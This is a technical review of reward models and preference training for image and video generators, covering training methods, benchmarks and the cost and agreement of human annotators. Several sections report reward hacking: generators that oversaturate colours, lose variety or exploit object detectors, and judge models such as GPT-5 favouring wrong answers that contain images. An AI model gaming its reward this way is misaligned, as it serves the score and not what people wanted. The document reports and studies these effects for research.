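A five-second clip at 24 frames a second has 120 frames, and GRPO needs a group of clips for each prompt. Xue and colleagues used 8 H800 GPUs for Stable Diffusion, 32 for flow-based image models and 64 for text-to-video. They also reduced the training videos to 480 × 480 pixels. Training on single images would take less compute, but they found it gave poor results on video.

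Video output is also harder to judge. Every frame of a clip may look good while a runner's legs pass through each other, and a smooth, attractive clip may show the wrong event. A single overall preference would not separate these faults, so Liu and colleagues' VideoAlign project collected separate judgements of visual quality, motion quality and text alignment (fidelity to the prompt). The project used 12 video generators to turn 16,000 prompts into 108,000 videos. Professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs and chose a winner or a tie on each criterion. They also scored each video separately, but the comparisons produced the more accurate reward model.

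Ties need a change to the Bradley–Terry formula. If rA and rB are the two scores, VideoAlign's reward model, VideoReward, uses

P(A wins) = exp rA / (exp rA + θ · exp rB),

with θ = 5. (The paper prints θ next to the wrong score in this line, which would limit A's chance of winning to 20% however good it was.) The chance that B wins has the same form with the scores swapped, and the rest is the chance of a tie. Two equal videos have a 67% chance of a tie and a 17% chance each of winning. With a gap of 2 in A's favour, A wins 60% of the time and B 3%, and 38% of comparisons are ties. Training on ties taught the model to give similar scores to videos that people couldn't separate. The ordinary formula often left large gaps between them.

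VideoReward is a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. Such models can give the same video a different visual score when the prompt changes. VideoReward avoids this by scoring appearance and motion before it reads the prompt, and text alignment afterwards.

DanceGRPO used these scores as its reward on HunyuanVideo, an open video generator. The visual score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and the motion score from 1.37 to 3.85. Xue and colleagues describe the motion gain as 181%, but scores of this kind have no fixed zero, so only the difference of about 2.5 points is meaningful. Because the model was trained to raise these scores, the better evidence is that human artists preferred the trained model's videos in a test with 200 prompts. Xue and colleagues left text alignment out of the reward because its scores were too unstable, so the reward did not penalize videos for drifting from their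 prompts. They trained the version that starts from a given picture on motion alone, because the picture already fixes most of the appearance and content.

### Dual-IPO: updating the reward model as well

A reward model learns from the faults of the generators whose outputs it was trained on, and a generator's faults become subtler as it improves. *Dual-IPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore updates the generator and the reward model in turn. The reward model is a large vision-language model, first trained on about 6,000 human-labelled pairs of videos to explain its reasoning and choose the better video. After that, it labels new data without people. The generator makes eight videos for each caption, and the ones the reward model ranks best and worst become a preference pair for training the generator with Diffusion-DPO. To update the reward model, the method runs it several times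 on each new pair, takes the majority vote as the label and discards uncertain results.

Each round uses about 100,000 pairs, which implies some 800,000 generated videos. A round takes two weeks on average with 128 GPUs, or roughly 43,000 GPU-hours.

| Generator | VBench score before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 80.91 | 82.74 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 81.61 | 84.63 |
| Wan-1.3B | 84.26 | 86.28 |

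On VBench, an automatic measure of video quality and fidelity to the prompt, the smaller CogVideoX-2B scored higher after preference training than the larger CogVideoX model did without it. However, Yang and colleagues monitored VBench scores during training and updated the reward model when the scores fell, so the benchmark isn't fully independent of the method. Human raters also preferred the trained CogVideoX-2B overall, although they saw no difference in consistency in 40.5% of comparisons.

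The fourth round is the best test of the alternation. CogVideoX-2B scored 82.74 after the third round. Its score fell to 82.33 when the team kept the reward model fixed for the fourth round, and rose to 82.91 when they updated it. These results support the alternation, but the differences are small and come from single runs.

A more accurate reward model also helped less than one might expect. On videos from CogVideoX-2B and Wan-1.3B, Dual-IPO's reward model agreed with human labels 81% of the time, compared with 65% for VideoAlign's, partly because Dual-IPO's had been trained on videos from CogVideoX-2B. Yet after one round of Diffusion-DPO, the generator trained with Dual-IPO's reward model scored 81.54 on VBench, and the one trained with VideoAlign's scored 81.27. Updating the reward model also adds no new human judgements, so if the model misses a fault every time it judges a pair, a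 majority vote will miss it too.

### Reward Lightning: preferences in fast generation

A well-trained generator is still slow if it needs dozens of steps per video. Distillation trains a faster generator to match the original's output in a few steps, but the faster version may lose some of the qualities people preferred. *Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines distillation with preference training for Wan2.2, an open video generator with 14 billion parameters.

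Their reward model works on the generator's compressed internal representation, called the latent space, without converting it into pixels, which saves memory and time. In the team's comparison, training through VideoAlign's pixel-based model was possible with only one frame of 448 × 448 pixels, which can't show motion. The latent reward model handled at least 81 frames at 1280 × 720 and took 29% less time. It also agreed with people on 87% of comparisons on VideoAlign's benchmark, excluding ties, compared with 74% for VideoAlign's own model.

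The fast generator learns from two signals. A discriminator, trained to tell real videos from generated ones, pushes it towards realism, and a reward model pushes it towards what people prefer. Both use the same underlying network and differ only in their final layers. Cheng and colleagues argue that separate networks push the generator in conflicting directions. To test this, they measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. It was −0.14 with a pixel-based reward model, −0.06 with a separate latent one and 0.41 with the shared network. The shared network therefore made the gradients agree much more, although the first two values are close to zero, which means that the gradients from separate networks were more unrelated than conflicting.

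The preference signal is supposed to stay weak until the videos look realistic. Its weight is exp(−d²), where d is the amount by which the discriminator's loss exceeds 0.5. But the loss as printed in the paper is low when the discriminator easily spots generated videos, so the formula would give preferences full weight when they are supposed to be weak. Whichever way the code works, the changing weight did better than a constant one in the team's tests.

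| Model | Network passes per video | Consistency | Motion | Appearance | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 80 | 97.34 | 79.59 | 69.48 | 84.23 |
| Wan2.2, without further training | 4 | 80.15 | 61.24 | 56.43 | 68.52 |
| TurboDiffusion, distillation only | 4 | 94.53 | 75.62 | 63.28 | 83.51 |
| Reward Lightning | 4 | 97.26 | 77.48 | 68.71 | 85.83 |
| Reward Lightning | 1 | 92.54 | 70.16 | 62.83 | 82.42 |

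These are VBench scores. The paper calls the consistency column text alignment, but the scores in it measure how well the subject and background stay the same. With four passes, Reward Lightning has a higher overall score than the original model but scores slightly lower on each of the three components shown. Human raters preferred Reward Lightning in 29.6% of comparisons, the original in 26.2% and neither in the rest. These results suggest that Reward Lightning roughly matches the original with a twentieth of the network passes.

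### How generators exploit visual rewards

A visual reward model is easy to exploit because it learns from a limited range of pictures. If people slightly preferred vivid colours in the training pairs, a generator can keep raising its score by making colours stronger, well past the point where anyone would like the result. Flow-GRPO provides some of the clearest measurements of this damage. It tests the same model, trained with and without the KL penalty, on ordinary prompts using quality measures that were not part of the reward.

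| Training on the GenEval reward | GenEval | Image quality (DeQA) | Predicted preference (ImageReward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Without KL penalty | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| With KL penalty | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |

Both trained models put the right objects in the right places, but the one without the penalty produced much uglier pictures. An object detector can recognise a giraffe even when it is badly drawn. The penalty prevented nearly all of the damage but made training take longer. Stopping early did not have the same effect, and Liu and colleagues still saw reward hacking on some prompts.

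When Flow-GRPO used PickScore as the reward, removing the KL penalty left quality scores intact, but the model lost its variety. Its pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results for the same prompt. A reward that scores each picture separately can't detect this, because the hundredth copy of an attractive picture scores as well as the first. Xue and colleagues left the KL penalty out of DanceGRPO because it made little difference to performance. This is consistent with Flow-GRPO's result, since a model can keep its reward while losing variety.

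DanceGRPO remedies poor image quality by adding a second reward. Training the image generator FLUX on HPS alone raised its HPS score from 0.304 to 0.372 but gave some pictures an unnatural, "oily" look. Its GenEval score, which measures how well it follows prompts, fell from 66% to 56%. Adding CLIP as a second reward raised GenEval to 69% and made the pictures look more natural, though HPS reached only 0.343. DanceGRPO combines the relative scores within each group instead of the raw rewards, so that neither reward dominates because of its scale. Stable Diffusion 1.4 improved on GenEval even with HPS alone, so a second reward isn't always necessary.

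For video, Xue and colleagues found that giving each clip in a group different starting noise led to unstable training and reward hacking. When the clips share the same starting noise, they differ only because of the random choices made during denoising, so a clip can't score higher than the others because of more favorable starting noise.

Reward models can also learn shortcuts. Reward Lightning's training data includes easy pairs, such as a real video against a generated one, which a model can rank correctly by spotting superficial artefacts. Cheng and colleagues cap the score gap for easy pairs, so that a pair stops contributing to training once its gap reaches the average for hard pairs. Without the cap, the reward model's accuracy, counting ties, fell from 72% to 62%.

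Reduced motion is a particular risk for video, because a still picture never flickers and its subject never changes shape. After three rounds of Dual-IPO, CogVideoX-2B's scores for flicker, smoothness and background consistency rose slightly, which would also happen if its videos contained less motion. Human raters preferred its motion, though, which makes that explanation less likely.

Cheng and colleagues report a more suggestive comparison. DMDR, which adds a pixel-based reward to distillation, scored higher than the distillation method DMD2 on appearance (68.57 against 64.38) but slightly lower on motion (71.85 against 72.53). The motion score combines smoothness with the amount of movement, and the two methods differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the reward suppressed movement. When they instead added their latent reward model to DMD2, in a test that starts from a given picture,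 motion rose from 73.33 to 74.31 and appearance from 67.78 to 68.63. That would be consistent with the idea that a reward model has to evaluate the whole clip to preserve its motion.

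## Can one reward model judge text, images and video?

VideoReward scores only videos and PickScore only images, but an assistant that can answer with a paragraph, a diagram or a short clip needs scores for all three. A company could train a separate reward model for each kind of output or one model for all of them. A shared model needs only one training pipeline, and what it learns about following instructions in text might help it judge pictures. However, its scores for different kinds of output may not be comparable, some kinds have far less training data, and videos have to meet different standards from essays.

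### What transfers between kinds of data

In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained the same model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, on different kinds of preference pairs and tested it on nine tasks covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. For each pair, the model could choose either output or call a tie. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on five of the tasks and the average over all nine.

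| Training pairs | Text answers | Answers about images | Generated images | Generated videos | Generated audio | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 51.9 | 47.4 | 39.7 | 21.9 | 46.7 |
| Text answers | 74.3 | 54.7 | 45.4 | 43.9 | 56.0 | 57.1 |
| Answers about images | 74.5 | 59.6 | 41.5 | 48.8 | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| Generated images and videos | 52.3 | 45.8 | 58.9 | 64.8 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
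| All of these | 75.3 | 60.2 | 58.4 | 64.1 | 64.0 | 65.4 |

Training a model to judge answers about images also helped it judge plain text, but training it to judge generated images and videos made it worse at both of these tasks. Training on all of these tasks together avoided this interference. The shared model is still mainly a convenience, because choosing the better of the two specialists trained on visual data for each task would give an average of 64.8%, half a point below the shared model's.

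The audio results overstate what the model learnt, since none of the training pairs contained audio. The starting model gave its verdicts in words, while the trained versions gave scores. The team counted two scores as a tie if they differed by less than a threshold, which it chose to maximise accuracy. On generated-audio pairs without ties, the starting model was right 54.8% of the time and the fully trained model 66.4%.

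About half of the 317,000 training pairs concerned answers about images, and less than 4% concerned generated videos. The shared model still did better on generated videos than on generated images, which had six times as many pairs, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the differences in performance between tasks.

Text data can help a multimodal reward model, but it can't teach the model to check an answer against an image. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on 63,000 text-only pairs and, separately, on two million pairs about images. The text-trained version did better on MM-RLHF's test pairs (82.3% against 64.1%), but much worse on pairs that tested for visual hallucination (62.6% against 95.5%). Adding multimodal pairs to the text data didn't improve the model at judging text, and ordinary language models trained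 on the same text did better at it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the reward model by input type, with a separate one for text.

### Why a paragraph's score can't be compared with a picture's

Choosing a reward model by input is safe because the same model then scores every answer to a prompt. A problem arises when the policy can answer one prompt in different media. Suppose 62% of people prefer a written explanation to a diagram. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the explanation should score 0.5 higher. But if the reward model was trained only on pairs of the same kind, text against text and picture against picture, adding 2 points to every picture's score would not change its loss or accuracy on such pairs, because the gap within each pair would stay the same.

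The policy would behave very differently. Under the exact solution to the penalised objective,

new odds of drawing = old odds × exp[(r_picture − r_text)/β].

Suppose the policy initially draws a diagram 20% of the time, so the odds are 0.25, and β is 0.5. With calibrated scores, the diagram scores 0.5 points below text, and the trained policy draws one 8% of the time. If the reward model adds 2 points to every picture, the diagram scores 1.5 points above text, and the policy draws one 83% of the time, even though most people wanted text.

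GRPO doesn't correct this, because subtracting the mean of a mixed group leaves the pictures just as far above the paragraphs. Averaging pictures and paragraphs separately would remove any real advantage along with the false one. The remedy is to collect comparisons between pictures and paragraphs. In the example, the scores imply that pictures win 82% of the time, but people choose them 38% of the time. The difference in log-odds is 2, so subtracting 2 from each picture's score corrects the scores on average. A single correction still can't be right for every prompt, since people asking for directions may want a map and people asking for a definition usually don't.

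If each prompt calls for only one kind of output, the extra points cancel out in GRPO. They still matter when a company compares scores across prompts, for instance by keeping every training example that scores above 3.

### Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in December 2025, provides evidence of such a bias. It has 1,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, producing answers that interleave text and images, and solving visual problems. The outputs come from 23 models and agents. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first output scores 50%.

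| Judge | Image generation | Image editing | Interleaved answers | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 58.6% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% |

Human experts agree with each other more than 90% of the time on these pairs. PickScore's result matters because researchers have used PickScore as a training reward, including in Flow-GRPO. They have also used CLIP and HPS this way, and the versions tested here, CLIPScore and HPSv2, did even worse, at 51.0% and 54.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that these older reward models learnt from the outputs of weaker generators and can't judge the outputs of newer ones well.

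In the visual reasoning task, some solutions contain only text and others also contain sketches or marked-up images. The next table covers pairs in which only one solution reached the right answer.

| Judge | Both text only | Both with images | Only the right solution has images | Only the wrong solution has images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.6% | 50.4% | 81.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5 | 80.3% | 67.0% | 88.0% | 40.0% |
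| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 84.8% | 87.0% | 72.0% |

GPT-5 chose the wrong solution more often than the right one when only the wrong one had images. If quality differences were equally large in the last two columns, its choices would match a score that gives 0.8 points for being right and 1.2 for containing images. For Gemini 3 Pro, the values are about 1.4 and 0.5. A policy trained on GPT-5's verdicts could therefore gain more from adding images than from getting the answer right.

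Newer judges have made little progress on this benchmark. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 72.0% on image generation and 75.4% on editing, using a separate 9-billion-parameter model for each task. These scores are impressive for models of that size, although one of the training datasets also supplied prompts for the benchmark. *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 74.9% on editing, the same as its predecessor.

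A reward can also reinforce a model's reliance on the wrong input. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, asked models about the sound in clips where the picture and audio came from different recordings, such as a cello on screen and a trumpet on the soundtrack. The picture influenced the answers about as much as the sound did. Reinforcement learning didn't remove this reliance on the picture, and rewards from a judge model increased it, because in ordinary clips a model can also get the right answer from the picture. Training on mismatched clips labelled according to the sound cut the picture's share of the influence from 56% to 22%.

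### What filtering for consensus leaves out

The human figure of over 90% is less impressive than it looks because Hu and colleagues kept only pairs on which annotators largely agreed. For the three generation tasks, three annotators rated each pair on a seven-point scale, and the team dropped pairs with widely spread ratings, averages near the middle or a tied vote. Annotators agreed 95.6% of the time on the remaining pairs, about half of the total. For the reasoning task, all three annotators had to agree about whether a solution's reasoning was sound.

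This makes sense for a test, since a judge can't be right or wrong about a pair that splits people evenly. But a reward model in use has to score contested pairs as well. If half of all users prefer a plain poster and half a busy one, the two should get the same score. A reward model that scores the busy poster 2 points higher loses nothing on the benchmark, yet it will push a generator towards busy posters for everyone. *Omni-Reward* includes ties, which helps, but Jin and colleagues also discarded pairs with conflicting preferences. RubricRM's newly labelled training pairs were selected even more strictly, since three experts had to agree on the winner and the two images had to be more than 5 points apart on a ten-point scale.

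Another filter in Multimodal RewardBench 2 has the opposite effect: it was meant to remove easy pairs, which lowers every judge's score. Before any person saw the generation pairs, nine AI models judged each one in both orders, and the team discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. For example, if 40% of ordinary pairs are easy and a judge gets 98% of those and 75% of the others right, its overall accuracy is about 84%, and removing all the easy pairs would lower it to 75%.

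The filter also removes pairs on which nearly all the models agree and are wrong. Nobody knows how many there were, since people never labelled them. These may be the most important cases for training, because a policy can exploit a fault that most judges miss, and combining several judges wouldn't help.

### Criteria that change with the task

A judge can be good at one criterion and poor at another, and a single preference label doesn't show the difference. When judging the image edits in *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.83 on whether an edit followed the instruction, 0.60 on whether the rest of the picture stayed the same, and 0.45 on visual quality.

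*Omni-Reward* judges each pair by a written criterion, so the better response can change with the criterion. One photo may be better for "realistic lighting" and the other for "a cheerful mood". All 3,725 of its test pairs come with such criteria. On the seven tasks it could attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model, chose correctly 66.5% of the time with ties included and 76.7% with them excluded. The paper's own model scored 64.8% and 74.5% on the same tasks. Without the training examples that had written criteria, its accuracy on text answers fell from 75.3% to 54.9%, evidently because general preference data had taught it one fixed idea of quality.

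For each prompt, RubricRM writes its own criteria, gives each one a weight, scores both images on every criterion from 0 to 4, and adds up the weighted scores. Suppose image A scores 4 for spelling and 2 for composition, and image B the reverse. For a poster with a long title, spelling might have a weight of 0.7 and composition 0.3, so A wins by 3.4 to 2.6. For a landscape with a small signpost, the weights might be reversed, and B wins by the same margin. *Omni-Judge* (2026), which assesses videos with sound, also varies the input for different criteria. It judges the beauty of the audio from the audio alone, so attractive pictures can't raise that score.

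*FIRM-Video* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by checking individual facts before giving a score. To judge whether a video follows its prompt, a language model turns the prompt into yes-or-no questions and rates the importance of each from 1 to 5. For "a red kite flies over a beach while a dog runs below", the questions might cover the flying kite (5), its colour (2), the beach (3) and the running dog (5). If the kite is blue and everything else is right, the video gets 13/15, or 87%, which the system converts to a rating on a five-point scale.

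To judge whether events are physically plausible, another model first lists the people, objects and actions in the video without seeing the prompt, so that it doesn't overlook things the prompt didn't mention. The system then asks about faults in each one and averages the results by object or action, so a crowded scene doesn't score lower just because it leads to more questions. For visual quality, the system checks for a fixed list of defects, such as blur and flicker.

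Running several large models on every video is expensive, so the team used the process to produce 88,000 examples and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them to give the analysis and score directly. On 250 videos rated by experts, its scores were off by an average of 0.78 points out of five. The same model before training was off by 1.33, GPT-5 by 1.08 and the full checking process by 0.73. Most of the trained model's advantage over GPT-5 came from judging physical plausibility, while GPT-5 was slightly better at judging whether videos followed their prompts. The experts rated the videos using the checklists' definitions of the criteria, which favours the trained model. On an outside benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better overall than the trained model.

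Checklists also give scores a more definite meaning. A score of "87% of the requests met" could apply to a paragraph or a picture, but it wouldn't show which of the two a user would prefer.

### Does an accurate judge train a better model?

One easy way to test a judge's usefulness is best-of-N selection, in which a model produces several outputs and the judge picks one. Hu and colleagues tested seven judges this way, with eight outputs per prompt. Judges with higher benchmark scores picked better outputs on all four tasks, with correlations above 0.8. When GPT-5 was the judge, the image generator FLUX rose from 73% to 79% on a test of following prompts, and GPT-4o rose from 32% to 45% on a test of visual reasoning.

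Selecting from eight videos with FIRM-Video's model also worked well, raising the VBench scores of three generators by 1.1 to 2.0 points over random choice. However, the team used whichever of the model's three ratings best suited each part of VBench. The combined score can therefore come from different videos, so it overstates the gain from choosing a single video. The team has not yet trained a generator with the model.

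Best-of-N puts much less pressure on a judge than training does. Choosing from eight outputs can make any particular output at most eight times as likely as before, while reinforcement learning with a small β can increase its probability far more. A flaw that appears in one output in a million will almost never be among the eight, but a policy can learn to produce it every time if the judge scores it highly.

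The pairs compared in training are also harder to judge than the average benchmark pair, because GRPO compares several outputs of the same model, which tend to be similar. On image generation, Gemini 3 Pro was right about 79.7% of pairs from different models but only 70.4% of pairs from the same model. Taking a majority vote of nine verdicts raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average accuracy only from 71.3% to 72.5%, so most of its errors are consistent rather than random.

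In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using either their own reward model, BaseReward, or a rival, R1-Reward. BaseReward was about ten points more accurate on two benchmarks, but R1-Reward was about nine points more accurate on the third, the original Multimodal RewardBench. They also tried a simple rule that gave 1 for an answer matching the known solution and 0 otherwise, and tried combining that rule with BaseReward.

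| Reward used in training | Mathematics (MathVista) | Conversation (WildVision) | Hallucination test | General (MMStar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.8 | 48.4 | 43.1 | 54.7 |
| R1-Reward | 61.2 | 51.4 | 44.9 | 55.7 |
| BaseReward | 60.9 | 54.0 | 45.4 | 56.3 |
| Rule | 63.1 | 46.4 | 46.3 | 55.7 |
| Rule and BaseReward | 64.3 | 54.0 | 47.5 | 56.9 |

The paper says that BaseReward beat R1-Reward on every test, but its results show this for only seven of nine, mostly by about a point or less. Choosing between them by Multimodal RewardBench alone would still have meant picking the slightly worse reward model. Both models judged about 83% of the mathematics pairs on that benchmark correctly, yet training on either left the policy slightly worse at mathematics than before. These differences are small and come from single runs, but a simple check of the final answer did better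 than both reward models.

The combination gives 1 to a correct answer and σ(score) to any other. This brings back the calibration problem. A wrong answer with a score of 0 receives 0.5, but if training had happened to place all scores 3 points higher, it would receive 0.95, almost as much as a correct one. GRPO's rescaling within each group offsets only part of this shift. The combination worked well here, but another reward model with the same accuracy might need its scores shifted first.

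The number of answers a reward model judges at once also affects training. R1-Reward compares answers two at a time, so a group of eight needs 56 comparisons if each pair appears in both orders, and much of the policy's training time goes to waiting for the results. BaseReward needs eight separate scores. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores all the answers in a single pass, which also allows direct comparison between them. With GRPO, its reward model made training more stable than one that scores each answer alone, and the resulting policy gave much better open-ended answers.

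## How much work do preference judgements demand of annotators, and what reduces it?

A reward model that scores a whole group of answers in one pass still has to learn from judgements that people made one at a time. These judgements take time and money, and annotators have to watch a video before they can judge it. Accuracy matters as well as speed, because a label made in seconds may be so noisy that a company needs several of them to get as much information as one careful label would give.

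### Time and cost per judgement

Long videos are especially laborious to judge. Islam and Song (2026), in *PLAYLISTEVAL*, asked people to check 152 preference pairs from a benchmark about YouTube video collections, each collection being about 100 hours long. Every question drew on two segments of up to 30 minutes, and the answers differed in details visible on screen. Annotators didn't have to watch both segments in full, because a vision-language model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, had picked out the moments relevant to the question and to each sentence of the answers. The interface also underlined the words that differed. Annotators' median times still ranged from 7 to 11 minutes per pair. The question and both answers total about 540 words, which take a little over two minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Annotators probably spent most of the time checking the video and writing the required explanation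 of at least 20 words.

Three annotators judged each pair, and the work took 87 hours in total. At the average pay of $8.23 an hour, that comes to about $716, or $4.71 per pair and $1.57 per rating.

Short clips take much less time to watch. In *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), seven people compared generated videos lasting five to eight seconds. The vote buttons unlocked after ten seconds, so the 2,696 votes took at least seven and a half hours. That minimum is under a tenth of the time spent on Islam and Song's 456 ratings, though the real total must have been higher. At the same ten-second minimum, judging each of VideoReward's 182,000 training pairs once would take about 500 hours.

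Papers on images often report the number of labels but not the hours spent on them. The labelling for MM-RLHF took two months, and the hours can only be estimated roughly. Fifty people working full time for 40 days would have had about half an hour for each of the 30,000 questions, but they may well have worked fewer hours.

With text, ranking several answers at once, as InstructGPT's annotators did, reduces the reading needed per comparison. At 240 words a minute, reading nine 200-word answers takes seven and a half minutes, or 12.5 seconds for each of the 36 pairs, compared with 100 seconds to read two answers for a single comparison. Because the 36 pairs overlap, they provide less information than 36 separate comparisons. The reduction is probably smaller for video, since few people can keep nine clips in mind.

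### Why agreement figures differ so much

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label. Kappa and alpha correct it for chance, using

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two people who guess between two equally popular options agree half the time, so a raw agreement of 75% becomes 0.5.

Studies of generated video report very different levels of annotator agreement. *UVE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.80 for comparisons on 15 aspects, such as flicker and natural motion. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.18 for comparisons of three closely related generators. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the same five annotators compared videos and also passed or failed them one at a time. The table adds figures for other tasks. Islam and Song's raw agreement is calculated from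 their report that all three annotators agreed on 126 of the 152 pairs.

| Task | Source | Raw agreement | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking text answers | Ouyang and colleagues | 72.6% | – |
| Comparing generated images, edits and mixed answers, without contested pairs | Hu and colleagues | 95.6% | – |
| Choosing between two answers about long videos | Islam and Song | 89% | 0.78 |
| Comparing generated videos, without pairs that left annotators unsure | Wang and colleagues | – | 0.80 |
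| Passing or failing one generated video | Lian and colleagues | 77.3% | 0.49 |
| Comparing two generated videos | Lian and colleagues | 54.7% | 0.35 |
| Comparing videos from six different generators | Inbasekar and colleagues | 66.9% | 0.27 |
| Comparing videos from three versions of one generator | Li and colleagues | 59.4% | 0.18 |

Agreement depends heavily on the choice of pairs, so these figures don't show which annotators are more skilled. Wang and colleagues labelled their videos themselves and discarded every pair they couldn't judge confidently. Three other people then labelled a sample of the remaining pairs. Suppose annotators agree on 95% of clear pairs and 50% of unclear ones, and the data is split equally between the two. Overall agreement would be 72.5%, and dropping the unclear pairs would raise it to 95% without anybody judging more carefully.

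Li and colleagues' study included both very hard and very easy comparisons. Their three generators started from the same model and differed only in the reward used to train them further, so their videos were often hard to tell apart. When raters compared ordinary videos with deliberately worsened versions, they gave the expected answer for 347 of 360 pairs.

The effort also depends on what annotators are asked. Islam and Song's annotators had to decide which answer matched the video, and the underlining showed them where to look. Inbasekar and colleagues asked for an overall preference and allowed no ties, so annotators had to choose even when they could see no difference.

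Lian and colleagues' comparison is easier to interpret because the same people did both tasks, but the gap in raw agreement, 77% for single videos against 55% for pairs, exaggerates the difference. The kappas imply that chance agreement was about 55% for single videos and 30% for pairs. Chance agreement can't fall below 33% with three options, so annotators probably had at least four when comparing pairs, which makes agreement harder. The alphas, which correct for chance agreement, are still higher for single videos, at 0.49 against 0.35.

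Wang and colleagues, by contrast, prefer pairs because people apply inconsistent standards when they rate videos one at a time. Both positions can be right, since two people may disagree about whether a video deserves 3 or 4 out of 5 but agree that a hand has six fingers. Lian and colleagues asked for a pass or fail on specific faults, such as deformed subjects and impossible physics. They cite a trial of multi-level scoring in which agreement between annotators (kappa) was below 0.1.

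Single labels also produce many pairs from few judgements. If 60 of 100 videos pass and 40 fail, matching every pass with every fail gives 2,400 preference pairs from 100 judgements. Lian and colleagues include pairs from different prompts, which a conventional comparison would not. However, a prompt for a still landscape is easier to satisfy than one for a gymnast, so the reward model may learn to favour landscapes. Pass-or-fail labels also don't rank the videos that pass, and the method trains the reward model to score them alike. This should discourage reward hacking, but the model doesn't learn what makes one passing video better than another.

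### What disagreement does to the labels

Suppose that every pair has one right answer, meaning the one most people would choose, and that each annotator independently gives it with probability p. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

For the 59.4% agreement in Li and colleagues' comparison of generators, the probability p that a single annotator is right is about 0.72. A majority of three annotators is then right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 80%, and a majority of five about 86% of the time. Using three annotators instead of one triples the work but reduces the share of wrong labels only from 28% to 20%.

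The noise also makes differences between models harder to detect. If most people would prefer model A's video on 60% of prompts, annotators who are right 72% of the time would choose it in 54% of comparisons. Detecting the smaller lead takes about five times as many judgements.

Even these estimates are optimistic, because annotators tend to make mistakes on the same pairs. In Islam and Song's study, 93.0% of individual ratings matched the intended answer. If the mistakes had been independent, the majority of three annotators would have been right on 98.6% of pairs, but it was right on 96.7%. In an extreme case, 19% of pairs would have an obvious answer and people would split evenly on the rest. Two annotators would still agree about 59.4% of the time, but adding more annotators wouldn't improve the labels.

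Purely random mistakes don't fit Li and colleagues' results either. For each prompt, raters compared the same three videos in pairs, in each of three rounds. By the same calculation, random mistakes at a rate of 28% would produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, for about 20% of prompts, but only 2% had one. Choices within a round mostly followed a consistent ranking, and the rankings differed between rounds.

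One of WorldJen's annotators, a co-author, judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer 89.7% of the time. If all annotators had shared this person's taste and consistency, any two would have agreed about 90% of the time instead of 67%. One person is weak evidence, especially since they may have remembered some earlier answers. But both results suggest that much of the disagreement comes from different tastes or standards.

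Noisy votes can still be useful in large numbers. WorldJen's votes separated the six generators into three clear tiers, although the order of the middle three remained uncertain. Ranking a few generators requires much less certainty about each pair than training a reward model to judge individual videos does.

### Fatigue, waiting and disturbing material

WorldJen's interface sensibly suggests a break after every 50 pairs, but every annotator got the same breaks, so the study can't show whether they helped. The annotator who worked through all the pairs twice was highly consistent, so at least one person could sustain the work. Islam and Song mixed in very easy questions to catch inattention, and annotators passed all 40 of these checks. Such questions can identify somebody who clicks at random, but a tired person may pass them and still miss a small detail in a video. In the earlier experiment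 with a warehouse robot, people's mental effort was not clearly different when they were asked for feedback at fixed times instead of volunteering it.

Waiting for videos to load adds time but no information. While an annotator watches one pair, Inbasekar and colleagues' software loads the next two, and it reloads any video that takes more than 12 seconds to start. As a hypothetical example, if loading took five seconds per pair, background loading would save someone with 750 pairs just over an hour. The ten-second lock on the vote buttons deliberately slows annotators down to ensure that both videos have been on screen long enough to judge.

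The same lock would be a bad idea for disturbing material because it would keep a violent clip playing after the annotator wanted to stop. Readers can stop at the first alarming sentence of a text, but viewers take in a shocking image at once. Annotators who may encounter such material need a way to stop or skip it, and a company can also blur previews, mute the sound and limit the time spent on it. The use of these precautions doesn't show how much distress they prevent.

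Screening prompts beforehand reduces annotators' exposure to harmful content. For WorldJen, an AI model flagged 276 prompts that raised copyright or safety concerns, and the team revised them and removed others by hand. This works for a benchmark of ordinary videos, but a reward model that has to recognise harmful videos needs examples of them, and someone has to check the borderline ones.

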